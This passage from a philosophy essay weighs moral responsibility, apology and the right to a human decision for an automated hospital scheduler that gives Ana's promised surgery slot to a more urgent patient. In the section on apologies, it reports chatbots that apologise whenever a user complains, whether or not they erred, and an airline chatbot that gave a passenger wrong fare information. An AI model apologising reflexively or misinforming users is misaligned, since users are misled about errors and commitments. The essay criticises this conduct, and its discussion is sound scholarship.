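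This argument depends on what it takes to act for a reason. On one view, a person must have something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act. On another, the fact must stand out to them when they think about what to do. Purves and colleagues say that artificial intelligence can meet neither condition, but they were writing in 2015 about weapons that could not hold a conversation. A current language model can write that Ben's danger outweighs Ana's promise, and may change its recommendation if Ben's danger passes. This makes it harder to say that moral considerations play no part in its choices, although it doesn't show that the model cares about Ben.

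Even if the scheduler has no reasons of its own, people may have had good reasons for building it as they did. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, such as a referee's. In one of its examples, a young woman with chest pain has a heart attack while waiting at a hospital, after a nurse correctly followed guidelines that put her low in the queue because of her age and sex. If the guidelines were bad, the people who wrote them are responsible. The same reasoning should apply to good guidelines. If the hospital's directors told their programmers to count promises because patients are entitled to rely on them, the right reason explains why the scheduler counts Ana's, even if the scheduler does not understand that reason.

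How much a motive matters also depends on the act. Ben has little reason to care why he got the slot, but Ana has more reason to care why the surgeon rings her. If she learned that the surgeon had rung only because the hospital's lawyer insisted, she would still have her explanation, but she might reasonably think less of the apology.

Purves and colleagues accept that their objection can be outweighed. They discuss a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without having the right reasons. They accept that it might still be an improvement, because it would kill fewer civilians. By the same standard, if a scheduler saves patients whom human managers would have let die, its lack of good motives is a poor reason to switch it off.

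### Someone to bear the weight

Ana might object to the scheduler for a reason that has little to do with its motives. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that judges owe defendants, and doctors owe patients, a decision made by someone who feels how much it matters. She assumes for the sake of argument that a machine gives unbiased answers and that human experts agree with them. She still thinks a judge who sends someone to prison for life should do more than read out the machine's answer. The judge should endorse the sentence for this defendant, knowing what it will mean for their life.

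Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and she bases it on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall named recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents. The judge can be hurt, imprisoned or bereaved just as the defendant can, and Susienka thinks this shared vulnerability is part of what allows one person to recognise another. On her view, using an identical computer program for every defendant would treat them all the same without recognising any of them.

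She adds that a machine judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This is too strong. A doctor who tells Ana that an operation like hers usually succeeds is also relying on other patients, and Ana would be foolish to ignore it. A fairer complaint is that the doctor must consider more than a statistic, and the improved scheduler already considers Ana's own promise.

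Many human officials don't feel the weight of their decisions. A judge who hears thirty cases before lunch may not remember any of the defendants by evening. Susienka would answer that such a judge ought to care, and that it is a failing in us if life-changing decisions don't move us. That is a reasonable answer about what defendants deserve, but a government choosing between judges and a machine has to compare the machine with the judges it has. If most of them are indifferent, automation takes away less than Susienka fears, although it still takes away the defendant's chance of getting a judge who cares.

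Some people would also give up recognition for a fairer result. Human judges can differ widely over the same case, as the federal judges given identical files did. A defendant might sensibly prefer a predictable five-year sentence from a program to an unpredictable one from a judge who agonised over it. Susienka concedes that people who have suffered biased treatment may want a machine to judge them, and she does not think we should necessarily stop them. This makes recognition look like Ana's claim under the promise, a real claim that Ana can give up.

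The defendant cannot give up everything on Susienka's list, however, because Susienka thinks that people who hand over such decisions also harm themselves. Judges who have to impose a harsh sentence in person keep asking whether the law is a good one, and citizens who leave public decisions to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society. The hospital could have this problem too. A surgeon who has to tell Ana for the second time that she has lost her slot may go straight to the director and demand more operating time. The scheduler's log contains the same two cancellations, but it will not lead to any change unless somebody reads it and cares about what happened to Ana.

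### Holding a machine responsible

If the scheduler wrongs Ana and no person is clearly to blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that we can close it by holding the machine itself responsible in a limited sense. He starts from our practices of blaming, correcting and punishing, rather than from what a machine is like inside. He notes that we already fine corporations, even though it is implausible that a corporation could respond to punishment as a guilty person should. We could similarly sanction or correct a machine to improve its behaviour. Tigard admits that this falls short of the full responsibility we assign to people and may not work on a machine more intelligent than we are.

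The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that if military robots are certain to make mistakes, engineers have a reason to build ones that can interpret human blame and respond to it. But a robot could do this without being blameworthy, just as a dog can learn from a sharp "no".

The comparison with corporations is also of limited help. A fine takes money from shareholders and may lead to a director losing their job, so it reaches people who can change what the company does. The scheduler owns nothing and has no job to lose. Retraining it might protect the next patient whose surgeon makes a promise, but it wouldn't help Ana. Alrawashdeh thinks victims need to be able to look a wrongdoer in the eye and say "you have wronged me". She says that telling a computer this is like accusing a heart attack of violating somebody's right to life.

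Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that machines cannot be responsible but doubts that the resulting gaps in responsibility are a special threat. Human wrongdoers, too, often do nothing to repair the harm they cause. Many prisoners have neither the money nor the opportunity to make amends, apologies often comfort no one, and people who behave better afterwards may only fear punishment. A machine can be fairly easy to reform.

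Blame can even make things worse. Gogoshin repeats the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota, which used to fire assembly-line workers for mistakes. The workers hid small faults until they became large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. Toyota then began to treat a reported fault as information about the whole system, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller says air traffic control made a similar change and had far fewer errors afterwards. Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in a machine agree beforehand on whether to use it, what its error rate is and whether it serves the public, and then share responsibility for the results.

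This is good advice for preventing broken promises. If the hospital punished surgeons for every broken promise, the surgeons would stop reporting them. But Gogoshin also says one main purpose of our practices is to get people to fulfil the duties their actions create, such as apologising and repairing harm. Toyota's method doesn't assign those duties to anybody, so Ana might never get her phone call.

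Other philosophers whom Gogoshin discusses try to settle in advance who will take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior person could agree to accept responsibility for whatever a military robot does, even without having caused it. Maximilian Kiener proposes that the people who develop and use a system take on a duty to answer for it, which may include apologising, checking on those it harmed and making sure the harm doesn't happen again. These duties don't require anyone to have been at fault, so they can apply even when the machine chose rightly.

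### Who can apologise to Ana?

The hospital might consider having a chatbot ring Ana, since chatbots often apologise. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) report in *Chatbot apologies* that when someone told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130, it replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be. When a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in a story it had written was male, it apologised for its "subconscious bias".

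Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, among them acknowledging what happened, accepting responsibility, having the standing to accept blame, feeling appropriate sorrow or guilt, and undertaking to put things right and not do it again. A bank's recorded apology to callers on hold has almost none of these. Smith treats the list as an ideal, so a chatbot that falls short might still be apologising in some weaker sense.

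Magnus and colleagues therefore give further arguments that a chatbot cannot apologise at all. An apology, like an umpire's call, does something instead of merely reporting something, and only a suitable speaker can do it. The speaker must have beliefs about themselves, which a chatbot does not acquire by repeating the word "I", and must be able to commit to behaving differently. A chatbot also tends to apologise whenever somebody complains, whether or not it has made a mistake. If a person did that, their apologies would soon mean very little.

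Magnus and colleagues accept that treating a chatbot's statements as if they were assertions can be useful, because the user may learn something true. But a user who pretends that the chatbot is sorry learns nothing from the pretence. They allow that this could change if a better chatbot apologised more fully for worse mistakes, refused to apologise when it had made none, and reliably signalled that it would avoid the same error in future.

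Some of these arguments will date faster than others. Magnus and colleagues observe that many chatbots retain nothing from one conversation to the next, but engineers can give a chatbot a memory. Whether it could have beliefs about itself or feel sorrow is as contested as Sparrow's claim about remorse. The requirement of standing is much harder to overcome, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. The surgeon promised Ana the slot, so neither a kindly porter nor a chatbot with a rich inner life could apologise for breaking that promise.

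People may still like a machine's apology. Magnus and colleagues mention an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and others, in which people judged a robot that apologised to be more competent and likeable. The more utilitarian participants responded better to compensation. These reactions are useful to a company that wants to keep its customers, but they don't show that it has given them what it owes them. Ana might feel better after a friendly message from a chatbot, but she still wouldn't have heard from her surgeon.

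The hospital can do some of what the chatbot and the surgeon cannot:

| What Ana is due | Chatbot | Surgeon | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account of what happened | Can give it | Can give it | Can give it |
| An apology for the broken promise | Cannot give it | Can give it | Can apologise only for its own part |
| Regret | Doubtful | Can feel it | Only the people who work there can feel it |
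| The next slot | Cannot give it | Cannot give it, because the scheduler controls the slots | Can give it |
| A better way of allocating slots | Cannot provide it | Can only ask for it | Can provide it |

The surgeon's apology is odd, because the scheduler gave the slot away. Like Williams's lorry driver, the surgeon may be blameless and still be the right person to speak to Ana. The surgeon may also owe her an ordinary apology for promising a slot that was no longer the surgeon's to give. The hospital let surgeons go on making promises after taking away their power to keep them, and only its managers can apologise for that with any authority.

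If the hospital's chatbot had promised Ana the slot, the hospital would have to answer for that promise too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The ruling shows that an organisation can be liable for a machine's words without anyone deciding whether the machine can make promises.

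Compensation is the easiest of these for an organisation to provide, and it may be the most useful for a loss such as Ana's numb hand, but it is a poor substitute for an explanation. A hospital that sends a cheque with a form letter may make matters worse if Ana concludes that it has paid her to stop asking. A manager who feels nothing can still tell her the truth, give her the next slot and change the rule about promises, and she would probably prefer that to a tearful apology followed by a third cancellation.

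### The right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She would let the public decide which ones, though she expects them to involve liberty, health and close relationships. She cites the philosopher John Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq as advocates of such a right. But Huq's article "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020) is sceptical of the usual justifications for one, and suggests that people might often do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. This seems correct if the aim is to avoid errors, but Susienka's argument is meant to hold even when the machine makes none.

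European law already contains a limited right of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

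The chance to give her point of view could be valuable to Ana, since she may be the only person to mention a promise made in a corridor. But the article doesn't require the person who intervenes to bear any moral burden, and it doesn't entitle Ana to an apology.

Much also depends on the word "solely". If a clerk glances at each of the scheduler's choices and clicks "approve", the hospital could say that a person made the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the European Court of Justice held that the agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders relied heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process, but someone still has to find out how heavily that person relies on the machine.

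Susienka doubts that human reviewers would often overrule a machine's decision. Professionals tend to follow a computer's recommendations even when they know its limits, and an organisation that bought the system to save time will not want employees to slow the work down. Reviewers may also have to explain to a manager why they rejected the scheduler's choice, but if they approve it they can blame the scheduler.

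The reviewer may take the blame instead. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, warned in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that such people can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a system they only partly control as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the inattentive safety driver and not the company that had left emergency braking to her.

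Reviewers who rarely overrule the scheduler may still be doing their job, because a scheduler that is usually right should rarely need overruling. The hospital could test them by occasionally including a decision it knows is wrong and seeing whether they catch it. It would also have to give them enough time, access to facts the scheduler lacks, and protection when they disagree with the scheduler. A reviewer who checks 120 allocations in a four-hour shift has two minutes for each, too little time to ring Ana's surgeon and ask about a promise.

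Even a careful human reviewer would approve the decision to save Ben, and Ana would still be waiting for an explanation, an apology and the next slot. If the hospital can afford only a few people to work alongside the scheduler, some of them should spend their time on patients who have rightly lost a slot, with the authority to offer them another one.
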